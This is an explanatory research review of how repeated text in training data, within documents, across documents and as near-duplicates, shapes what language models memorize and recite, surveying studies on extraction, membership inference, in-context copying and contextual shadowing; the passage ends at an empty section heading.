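# Repeated Text in Training Data and What Language Models Memorize: Copies Within a Document, Near-Duplicates and Safety-Relevant Facts

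## What counts as a repeat, and what counts as memorizing

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit the collection. The collection contains many repeats. News sites reprint each other's stories, travel sites publish the same advert with a different city in it, and one page may contain the same line a hundred times. Most repeated text is harmless, but some of it includes a person's telephone number or a false claim about a vaccine.

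Repeating a passage in training data makes a model more likely to reproduce it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) describe this in *FictionalQA* as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. Most of the evidence concerns copies in separate documents. The effect of copies inside one document is much less clear, partly because researchers use "repeat" and "memorize" to mean several things.

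### Documents and training windows

Models process text as tokens, strings of characters that are often a whole word and often part of one. A document is one web page, article, book or code file. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training makes small, the loss, as

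L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token, θ stands for the weights and f_θ is the probability the model gives. The loss would be lowest for a model that had stored the right next token for every opening in its training set, so the objective itself rewards memorizing. On average large models do little of it. The loss of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues studied, was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. But some passages had abnormally low losses, and those are the ones that matter here.

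A model trains on one fixed-length stretch of tokens at a time, called the training window, and can use only earlier tokens in that window to predict the next one. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). Windows have since grown, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes windows of 16K tokens (about 16,000) for most of training, then 32K and finally 512K.

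Documents rarely match the context window in length. In a filtered web sample of 386 million documents, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found a median of 451 tokens and a mean of 883, so a typical page fits easily but a book does not. The usual remedy, packing, joins documents end to end with a marker between them and cuts the result at fixed intervals, regardless of where documents begin or end. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) points out that most of the documents split this way are short enough to have fitted whole.

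Developers handle long documents differently. For Beam, Reflection AI cut them into window-sized pieces, moved the cut points on each pass over the data, and shuffled the pieces. In the later stages of training, it kept documents whole and dropped those too long for the window. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes an older method that took a crop of about 30,000 bytes from a document, joined ten such crops, and cut the result into windows of 2,048 tokens. With that method, a passage and its repeat late in a book might not fall in the same crop.

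Two copies in one document may not reach the model in the same training window. Suppose the text is cut every L tokens from a random starting point, and two short copies lie d tokens apart, with d smaller than L. A cut falls between them with probability d/L. Copies 4,000 tokens apart therefore share a 16,000-token window about three times in four, but almost never share a 4,096-token window. When they share a window, the model can use the first copy to predict the second, which researchers call in-context copying. When a cut separates them, training on the second copy is much like training on a copy in another document.

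Copies in separate documents can also end up in one window, because packing puts unrelated documents together. Unless the developer blocks it, the model can then look back from one document into the one before. Reflection AI blocks this with a mask that limits each token to its own document. Some developers have instead packed related documents together. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) includes a method that does this with a search tool, which would tend to bring copies from separate documents into one window. A study that reports only whether copies lay in one document or several therefore does not show which copies the model had in view together.

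### Four kinds of repeat

A within-document repeat is a passage or fact that occurs more than once in one document. For example, in an email thread where every reply quotes the earlier messages, the phone number in the sender's signature may appear ten times. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced strings repeated in this way. They list nine random-looking strings that each came from a single web page, including one of 87 characters that occurred 10 times on its page and one of 40 characters that occurred 311 times.

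"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" calls a string "k-eidetic memorized" if an attacker can get it out of the model and it appears in at most k training examples, where an example is a whole page. This way of counting has misled some readers, because a string memorized from one page may have been repeated many times in training. A string that occurs 311 times on one page still has k = 1. GPT-2's training also went through its data about 12 times, so even the string that occurs 10 times came up roughly 120 times.

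A cross-document repeat is text that appears in several documents, such as an agency story carried by many newspapers. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in C4, a widely used collection of web text, where a 61-word sentence about wedding decoration appears 61,036 times.

Near-duplicates, which some papers call fuzzy duplicates, are copies with some words changed, added or removed. In C4, Lee and colleagues found flight adverts that used the same sentences with different places and dates. One was for flights from Halifax to Basel "From May 2019 to October 2019", and another was for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik from April. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words, like a paraphrase or a translation.

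The last kind of repeat comes from the training schedule. Developers often train on the same data more than once, and each pass is called an epoch. To isolate the effect, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained one model with 44 million weights for one epoch on a full dataset and another copy for two epochs on half of it, so that both saw the same number of tokens. Training texts were clearly easier to tell from other texts with the second model. The score they used, explained below, was 0.744, compared with 0.620 for the first. A second epoch repeats every text equally, and each copy has the same surrounding text unless the cut points have moved.

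These kinds of repeat overlap, because "near-duplicate" describes how similar two copies are, while "within-document" and "cross-document" describe where they are. A contract that restates a clause with one date changed contains a within-document near-duplicate. A syndicated article is often a cross-document near-duplicate. Lee and colleagues give the example of two news items that differ only at the start, where one has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other has "(AP)".

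The term "intra-document" is not evidence that anyone studied repeats within a document, because it has other uses. Li and colleagues describe a common two-stage procedure for deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a training set. The second stage works "at an intra-document level", which means that it deletes parts of documents instead of whole ones. It removes any long enough string that occurs more than once in the entire collection, so most of the copies it finds may lie in different documents. "Intra-document causal masking" refers to the rule that keeps a token from attending to a neighbouring document.

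### Reciting, recalling and believing

A model may recite a passage, recall the fact in it, or treat the claim it makes as true. Different tests measure these, and a model that passes one may fail the others.

Reciting is the easiest form of memorization to test. Verbatim memorization means that the model can reproduce a training passage word for word, or nearly so, and extraction means getting it to do so. Carlini and colleagues call a string s extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some opening c. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, give the example of an email address that the model produces after the words "Their email address is". In practice, researchers give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. Most require an exact match, though a looser one also catches copies with trivial changes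 in spacing.

A model can match its training text without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. The Stanford AI Lab describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurred only once in the training data of the model Pythia 6.9B. The model completed the list perfectly, but so did an earlier version saved before training reached that passage.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for distinguishing memorization from guessing. It compares each training passage with similar text that the model cannot have seen, and counts the passage as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than almost all of the comparison texts. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from unseen pages about 24% as often as endings from its training pages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions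 were guesses. The test can also detect memorized passages that a model would, for all practical purposes, never produce. For Llama 3.1 70B and a set of books, probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token ending were already high enough to show memorization.

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. The standard score is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

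In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues made the cleanest measurement by re-running the last training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with one randomly chosen document inserted from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the original run, whose data was otherwise identical. Training once on a document that was new to the model raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This effect is measurable across many documents but hard to detect in most individual ones. A test for whether a document had been inserted reached an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

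That result needed an ideal comparison model, which no outsider has. Without any comparison model, AUC in the same experiment stayed within 0.07 of chance (0.5). *CheckMIABench* (2026) likewise found no attack that reliably scored above 0.5 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean that the test is weak, not that the model stored nothing. A high score doesn't predict recitation either, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could tell that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

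Recalling a fact means being able to use it under a new wording. Parametric recall means answering from the weights alone; if the prompt contains the answer, the model may copy it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test parametric recall by training models on news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events, then asking questions about them. Because the events are invented, the models could not have learned the answers from any other source. The experiment repeats information in two ways: the models train on the same documents more than once, and several documents describe each event. When these documents made up half or all of the training text, the models appeared to memorize the wording without any sign of generalizing from it. At 5%, the share the researchers settled on, question answering improved.

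Here, "belief" means a model's stable preference for one claim over competing claims across wordings, questions and decisions. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Mentioning a claim does not count as believing it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers implanted in models, the grader separates answers that only mention a false event from answers that treat it as established.

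A model can memorize a false claim without believing it. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) opens with the false sentence "People are either left-brained or right-brained" and notes that models probably encountered both text promoting such myths and text debunking them on the web. Given the first sentences of a popular article on the subject, a model might recite the next paragraph exactly, myth included, but answer no and give reasons when asked whether the myth is true. By the definitions above, it has memorized the paragraph, can recall what the myth asserts, and does not believe it. Similarly, according to the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around 7 billion weights can recite the opening of the first Harry Potter book, but this is no evidence that they believe the Dursleys are real people. A model can also hold a false belief without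 being able to recite any of the texts that taught it.

### Facts that matter for safety

Four kinds of safety-relevant fact run through the research, and a different outcome makes each one dangerous or useful.

| Kind | Example | Outcome that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A home address or phone number | Recitation, since one wrong digit makes the number useless |
| Hazardous knowledge | A step in making a biological weapon | Recall, since a user can apply the step in any wording |
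| Rules for AI behaviour | A policy that an AI system must not deceive its users | Belief, as it appears in decisions |
| Harmful false claims | A fake cure for a disease | Belief |

The most direct evidence concerns private data. Carlini and colleagues extracted 604 memorized passages from GPT-2, of which 32 contained contact information, half of it for private individuals. Rules present the opposite problem, because a developer may want the model to act on a policy, and a model that can recite it perfectly may still fail to follow it.

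Repeats inside one document raise three linked questions. The first is whether a second or tenth copy strengthens what the weights store, even when the model could have predicted that copy from the earlier text. The second is whether stronger storage leads to recitation, or whether the odds of reciting the passage stay at one in 10²⁵. The third is whether stronger storage or recitation changes which claims the model is more likely to make when someone asks in other words. Evidence on one question does not settle the next, and a result from copies in separate documents bears on the first question only if the copies inside a document reached the model in a comparable way.

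## How the number of copies affects what a model can recite

Researchers have found support for a link between the number of copies of a passage and a model's ability to recite it by counting copies in the training data of existing models, deleting copies and retraining, and planting passages a chosen number of times. The number of copies a model needs before it can recite a passage is much less settled, because it varies with model size, training set size, the prompt and the test used. In nearly all of these studies, the copies were in separate documents or the researchers did not record which document each copy came from.

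### Counting copies in existing training data

Later work usually starts from the measurement that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took sequences from the Pile, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted a sequence as extractable only if the model produced all 50 tokens exactly.

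A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so the researchers sampled by copy count. They sorted sequences into narrow buckets between 2 and about 900 copies and drew 1,000 sequences of each length from each bucket. One bucket, for example, held sequences that occur 724 to 861 times. The share that the models could recite rose log-linearly, which means roughly

share ≈ a + b · log n

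where n is the number of copies and a and b are constants. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 4 copies to 8 matters about as much as going from 400 to 800. At 100 copies, the model with 2.7 billion weights recited 53.6% of sequences when it had 150 tokens to start from. The formula must fail at high counts, since no share can pass 100%. It also has nothing to fit at the low end, because the buckets start at 2 and leave out text that occurs once.

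Some of these completions might have been good guesses. To check, the researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which had been trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly runs of numbers and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Longer prompts also increased recitation, with the largest model completing 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

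Carlini and colleagues counted occurrences across the whole training set and did not separate repeats within a document from repeats across documents. A string that occurs 100 times on one page would be counted the same as a string that occurs once on each of 100 pages. Software licences and similar boilerplate are common among heavily repeated text and mostly recur across documents, so the curve probably describes mainly cross-document repeats.

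### Removing copies and training again

Lee and colleagues had already tested the effect of removing copies by training models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two cleaned versions, one without near-duplicate documents and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

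| Training data | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The usual summary is that deduplication cuts recitation tenfold. This matches the first column, but after two epochs, the model trained without near-duplicate documents recited about one-sixth as much as the model trained on the original data.

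The middle row is the best evidence here about how the placement of copies affects recitation. Removing whole documents left the repeats inside the remaining documents intact, yet recitation still fell by a factor of six to ten. Some of the deleted documents must have contained internal repeats too, but copies in separate documents very likely account for most of what the original model recited.

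Cleaning did not fully remove the effect of copy count. Carlini and colleagues later prompted the same models with sequences from the original C4. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated strings recited 1.2%, while the original model recited 3.6%. Cleaning did not help with sequences that had more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that any practical method misses some versions of the most heavily copied text.

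Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, seem at first to contradict this. They compared C4 with the version that lacks near-duplicate documents, about 3% of the total, and found no significant difference in memorization. But they were measuring something else, namely how much a model's accuracy on a document depends on that document having been in the training set:

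mem(x) = E[accuracy on x, trained with x] − E[accuracy on x, trained without x]

Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct, and E is an average over many models. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents.

A document with many copies scores low on this measure, because a model trained without one copy has usually been trained on another. If a document has ten other copies, the chance that a random quarter of the data includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Deleting templates therefore does not remove the high-scoring documents, which were mostly unusual text such as tables, multilingual pages and text in capital letters,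 followed by reports of specific events.

This result matters for private data because it shows that a document that appears only once in the training data can leave its own trace in a model. It does not show that one exposure is enough, since each of these models trained for 60 epochs and therefore trained on such a document 60 times.

### Why counts from existing data mislead

Frequent text differs from rare text in more than its number of copies. Much of it comes from templates or is trivial to predict. Carlini and colleagues saw the effect of this in T5, a family of models that learn by filling in deleted words. T5 memorized at least 6.2% of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of sequences with 159 to 196 copies, and chance could not explain the gap. The sequences with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

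Individual sequences also break the pattern. GPT-Neo recited some that had few copies, which tended to be easy to complete. It failed on others with thousands of copies, often because it got one unimportant character wrong. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how simple a string is, and found that models need fewer copies to memorize strings that compress well.

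Counts of copies can also be too low, because an exact count misses near-duplicates. A sentence that is counted once may have hundreds of slightly altered versions elsewhere in the data. Well-known passages are also quoted, summarized and discussed, which may help a model learn them. In training data that nobody designed to test the effect of copies, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because of something else that tends to accompany repetition.

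### Planting passages a known number of times

If the number of copies of each passage is chosen at random, passages with many copies are, on average, no simpler or better known than passages with few. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, training models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly gave each test passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and removed from the rest of the data any documents that already matched a passage.

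The researchers inserted each copy whole, as its own document, between two ordinary documents. No training window held more than one planted passage, so the models never had one copy in context while predicting another. Hubble therefore isolates the effect of repeats across documents, and its numbers do not apply directly to copies within the same document.

The planted texts stood in for copyrighted material (passages from books and Wikipedia), private data (biographies and chats) and test sets (benchmark questions for grading models). The table shows how well a simple membership test, based on the model's loss, separated planted texts from texts with no copies. The scores are AUC for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens.

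| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Invented biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Text that appears once in the training data is nearly undetectable, while text that appears 64 times is almost always detected. Between those counts, detection depends considerably on the kind of text. A stronger test raised the score for exam questions at 16 copies to 0.943, but no test scored above 0.58 for a single copy.

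A model needs more copies of a passage to recite it than to show a detectable change in loss. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller training set, an effect on loss appeared at 4 copies, but exact reproduction began to differ only at 16. Benchmark answers are shorter, and one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The gains often depended on the question format. When Wei and colleagues added multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to the training data and then tested the models on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

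The experiment also partly tested whether a book's popularity affects memorization. The researchers planted passages from the most and least downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, expecting the models to memorize the popular ones better. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorized passages from popular books only slightly better. So popularity may distort the older counts less than simplicity does, at least for passages of 1,000 characters.

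Hubble's results make it hard to name a number of copies at which a model memorizes a passage. On nearly every task, models trained on 500 billion tokens showed weaker memorization than models trained on 100 billion, even though both saw the same passages the same number of times. In the larger set, each passage makes up a smaller share of the data and its copies are further apart, and the comparison does not show which difference matters more. Timing also had a strong effect. The finished model had not memorized passages whose copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorized more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

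A second planting experiment shows how much model size matters. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, planted book excerpts in a training set of about 83 billion tokens. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and filled a whole training window. They used 500 excerpts for each number of copies tested, from 1 to 128. Below 8 copies, no model reproduced 50 tokens exactly. At 8 copies, only the largest model, with 8 billion weights, did so, for 2 excerpts. At 128 copies, that model continued 248 of the 500 excerpts for 8,000 tokens without an error after a 50-token prompt. The model with 3 billion weights did this for 3 excerpts, and the model with 1 billion for none.

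### Position in the training window

Those results depend on starting the prompt at the first token of the excerpt, which was also the start of the training window. When Xu and colleagues started the prompt later in the excerpt, recitation dropped sharply, even for small shifts. Longer prompts made up some of the loss but never all of it. At the start of the window, short prompts worked best, especially in the smaller models, so longer prompts do not always extract more text.

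The researchers think the models use the opening tokens as an anchor for retrieving the rest. Hiding the special marker at the start of a document hardly changed recitation from the start of the window, so the marker is not essential to this retrieval. They also found that placing sensitive text deeper in the window during training made it harder to extract.

It isn't clear how far this result applies to ordinary training data. All the copies of an excerpt began at the same position in the window, whereas packing usually puts copies of a news story at different positions. A model trained on a passage at many positions might depend less on any one of them. The result also suggests that when a passage repeats within a document, the second copy is harder to retrieve because it starts later. This is still a guess, because no excerpt in the experiment had an earlier copy in the same window.

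### Text that occurs once

One copy has little effect on average, but some sequences may be exceptions. Duan and colleagues looked for them in two open models trained on deduplicated data, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They picked sequences that appeared early in training, apparently only once, and that compressed poorly, reasoning that sensitive information tends to look like this. They gave the model 32 tokens and counted the token edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real ones. They repeated this on versions of the model saved at intervals during training.

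The model never memorized the vast majority of the sequences. For the others, the number of edits went up and down from one saved model to the next rather than rising steadily. The model could not produce some sequences at step 10,000 but got them nearly right at step 19,000, without seeing them again in between. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring a sequence back. Duan and colleagues conclude that the text had been in the weights all along, and call this latent memorization. If they are right, testing only the finished model will miss some of what it has stored.

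This seems to conflict with Hubble, where memorization of passages from the first quarter of training weakened. The results may differ because the studies tracked different kinds of passages. Many of Hubble's planted passages had enough copies to become strongly memorized, so the model had more to forget, while most of the sequences Duan and colleagues followed were never strongly memorized.

The model may also have seen some of these sequences more than once. The filter looked for other training examples that shared a run of 30 or more tokens. But the paper's examples include a stock reply in Spanish from an Ubuntu chat bot and a blog disclaimer about checking product claims with the manufacturer. Texts like these exist in many versions with a name or a phrase changed. The filter also ignored repeats within one example, as k-eidetic counts do.

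In measurements that control exposure more tightly, the typical effect is less alarming. Banaei and colleagues measured a 2% rise in per-token probability after one exposure, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over a 50-token ending. A model that would have produced the ending once in a billion attempts would then produce it about once in 370 million, which is still too rare to matter in practice.

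### What models recite without a targeted prompt

Most of these tests give the model the opening of a training document, which few users would do. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared that method with more ordinary conditions in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). They tested Comma, a model with 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. They collected 10,000 outputs in each condition and searched the full training data for each output.

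When models were prompted with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of their outputs contained a span of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompts were openings of training documents. With no prompt, it reached 17.7% for Comma and 41.4% for OLMo 3. Most of the longest unprompted matches were boilerplate, such as licences, code and coding exercises, or, for the Danish model, formulaic notices from old newspapers.

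Barmina and colleagues then looked up how often each recited span occurs in the training data, using its first 50 tokens. The table covers the longest copied span in each unprompted output.

| Model and data searched | Occurs once | 2–9 times | 10–99 times | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 18% | 24% | 18% | 40% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 20% | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| OLMo 3 | 0% | 39% | 30% | 31% |

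The first column suggests that models can recite even text that occurs only once in their training data. Such spans appeared in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs and in 5.1% of its outputs when it was prompted with the openings of training documents. For OLMo 3, both figures were 0.4%. The researchers note that copies in OLMo 3's data are often neighbouring near-duplicate documents, so few spans occur only once.

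These figures are shares of what the models recited, not the chance that a model will recite a particular rare passage. If most of a training set occurs only once, that text can supply a fifth of the recited spans even though each passage in it is very unlikely to be recited. The models may also have seen a passage more often than a count of one suggests. A newspaper notice with a different name in its first line counts as a new text. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so it went through the data more than four times on average, and DFM Decoder made about three passes over its Danish text. The counts also include repeats within a document, so the nine copies of a span might all be in one document.

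The study shows that the usual test, which checks whether a model continues a training document with its actual next tokens, misses a lot of copying. Given the opening of a training document, the models produced its actual next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long copied spans came from other documents. Carlini and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2022. For text with 100 copies in the training set, 32.6% of outputs matched text somewhere in the set, but only 15.8% matched the expected ending.

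### Rare private and hazardous facts

Judging by copy count alone, a model will probably not recite a fact that appears in only one document. This prediction is less reliable when the model is large, the training set is small, training runs for many epochs, or the document came late in training. It is also of little use for identifying which facts will be exceptions.

Hubble's invented biographies show that results can vary even when the number of copies is the same. Each biography included details such as a person's birthplace, birth date, university, occupation and email address. At 16 copies, an attacker who knew the rest of the biography could use the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller training set to pick out the missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Results for some details, such as occupations and email addresses, also differed from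 those for others, so a model may retain only some of the facts on a page.

Information that a text only implies was even harder to extract. Wei and colleagues planted chats between people with assigned personalities in the training data. Given a username and ten personalities to choose from, the models did little better than chance. The best result for matching a personality to a username was 34%, at 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

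Exact copies may not be the best way to teach a model a fact. Hubble includes models trained on reworded biographies instead of identical ones. At high counts, the larger of these models supplied personal details from a name alone better than the model trained on identical copies. Repetition can therefore affect a model's ability to recite a paragraph differently from its ability to recall the facts in it.

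This matters most for hazardous knowledge, though none of the text planted in these experiments contained any. Counting exact copies will miss every document that describes a dangerous step in different words.

Copy count is also ambiguous for a phone number that occurs ten times in one email thread. This counts as ten copies on the 2022 curve, but Hubble has no equivalent.

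## Why a second mention in the same document teaches something different

When a fact is repeated within a document, a model can copy it from an earlier mention, which changes what the model learns from the repetition. Suppose an email thread contains the same phone number ten times and fits in one context window. The model has to recall or guess the number at the first mention, but by the tenth it can copy it from any of the nine before. Training changes the weights in response to errors, and a model that copies well makes few errors on the later mentions. Those nine mentions may therefore do little to store the number in the weights, although they do train the model to copy.

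### How models copy

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which combine two kinds of layer. Attention layers use units called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers often link them to stored facts.

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the window, do much of the copying. If token A came just before token B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. In the email thread, the opening digits of the number would lead the head to the digits that followed them last time. A standard test feeds the model 50 random tokens twice, using random tokens because stored knowledge cannot help predict them. It measures how strongly a head attends, on the second pass, to the token that came next on the first.

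Induction heads appear early in training and quite suddenly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens of web text under different settings. They fitted a formula for the number of weight updates before the heads appear:

U ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of windows in each update and C is the number of tokens in each window. Model size made no significant difference. With 512 windows of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 780 updates, or roughly 400 million tokens. Earlier estimates range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. Comma, one of the models in the previous section, trained on 2 trillion tokens, so even the highest estimate is 0.15% of its training. Large models can therefore copy for almost all of their training.

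Repetition inside the window helps produce these heads. Aoyama and colleagues selected web text so that fewer windows contained a repeated pair of tokens. This weakened the heads, and they did not form at all when only 30% of windows contained such a pair. In artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of web pages, head formation depended on how often a token recurred in the window and, more than twice as strongly, on how reliably the same token followed it. When recurrences made up 10% of tokens, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 20% of the time.

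Early in training, models copy too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested saved versions of Pythia on unfinished sentences in which one name occurs twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million weights gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in only 31.7% of such sentences, which is worse than chance. Its loss on ordinary text was still falling during this period. The researchers traced part of the error to a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. Heads that suppress the repeated name became effective later, and accuracy then rose to nearly 100%.

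A fully trained model therefore copies selectively. It predicts Mara Voss's number with confidence only where the surrounding text makes it clear that the number is about to appear again.

### The size of the training push

The effect of copying on training follows from the loss function. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. For the correct token y,

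p_y = exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The loss for this position is −log p_y, and its slope with respect to the correct token's score is

∂(−log p_y) / ∂z_y = p_y − 1

Training moves the score against the slope, so the upward push on the correct token's score is 1 − p_y. The push is 0.98 for a token with probability 0.02 and 0.05 for one with probability 0.95.

If the model gives one token of the phone number a probability of 0.02 at the first mention in a window and 0.95 at every later one, the total push from the ten mentions depends on how they are divided among windows.

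| Position of the ten mentions | Total push |
|---|---|
| All in one window | 0.98 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.43 |
| Two in each of five windows | 5 × 0.98 + 5 × 0.05 = 5.15 at most |
| One in each of ten windows | 10 × 0.98 = 9.8 at most |

Ten mentions in one window give about one and a half times the training signal of a single mention, while ten mentions in separate windows give up to ten times the signal of a single mention. These figures illustrate the mechanism; they rest on several simplifications and do not come from an experiment.

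A second mention in the same document teaches something different only if the model has already learned to copy. Before induction heads form, later mentions are as hard to predict as the first, so ten mentions in one window give nearly the full 9.8.

Each separate copy also pushes less as the model learns the fact, so 9.8 is the maximum total push. For a large model, the reduction over ten copies may be small. If each copy had the average effect that Banaei and colleagues measured, a relative increase of about 2%, the probability would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.024, and the total push would be 9.78. The reduction would be much larger for a small model that trains on the same documents for many epochs.

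The size of the push also doesn't show how much the model stores, because the push acts on a score that many weights contribute to. At the first mention, training can raise that score only by strengthening what the weights associate with Mara Voss. At a later mention, part of the push goes into the attention heads that found the earlier copy, so not all of the 0.05 goes towards storing the number. Some of it may, because the model can combine the earlier copy with what its weights store in one prediction.

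Finally, some tokens are harder to copy than others. After "you can reach me on", the model may not know whether a phone number, an email address or a day of the week comes next. Once the first digits match the earlier mention, the rest are almost certain. A later mention would then provide a moderate training signal on the first digits and almost none on the rest, but the model needs all of them to recite the number.

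The same arithmetic applies to copies in separate documents when packing puts them in one context window. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) describes a method that deliberately groups related documents and removes near-duplicates. Without this removal, the model may copy from the previous document, which makes training unstable.

### A fact stated just before its paraphrase

The closest thing to a direct test comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions that depend on them. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4. They had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights generate paraphrases of the news, discussions of its implications, or questions with answers, and then trained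 each model on its own output. Questions and answers worked best. On mathematics and coding, the larger models were then almost as accurate as they were with the news item in the prompt.

Park and colleagues then put the original news item at the start of each training conversation, before the paraphrase or the question. Models of every size they tested learned almost nothing from any of the three kinds of text. The researchers call this contextual shadowing and explain, as above, that the answer is easy to predict when the news item is in the context, so it produces little training signal. They warn that textbooks and scientific papers, which often define something and then use it, have the same structure.

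Each of these conversations is like a very short document that states a fact and then restates it in other words. The first statement should still have taught the model something, since it counted towards the loss. But each news item opened 1,024 conversations in the same wording, and the models probably soon learned to predict it perfectly. Training on the news item alone also gave poor results. Natural documents vary more in how they introduce a fact, so the effect may be weaker in them. The Qwen2.5 models could also already copy well before the experiment, and the questions tested whether they could recall the facts rather than recite the text.

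*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) reports that helpful context can make learning more efficient if it is gradually removed. In the experiment, a Llama 3.2 model learned to transform strings according to fixed phrasebooks, with excerpts from the phrasebooks in its context at first. The researchers randomly dropped a growing share of the rules from the excerpts until none were left after 60% of training. The model needed fewer examples than one that never had the excerpts. Unlike in shadowing, the model increasingly had to manage without the context. Ordinary training may sometimes have a similar effect, when the text is cut between a statement and its restatement on one pass over the data but not on another.

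### Clustered repeats in a labelling task

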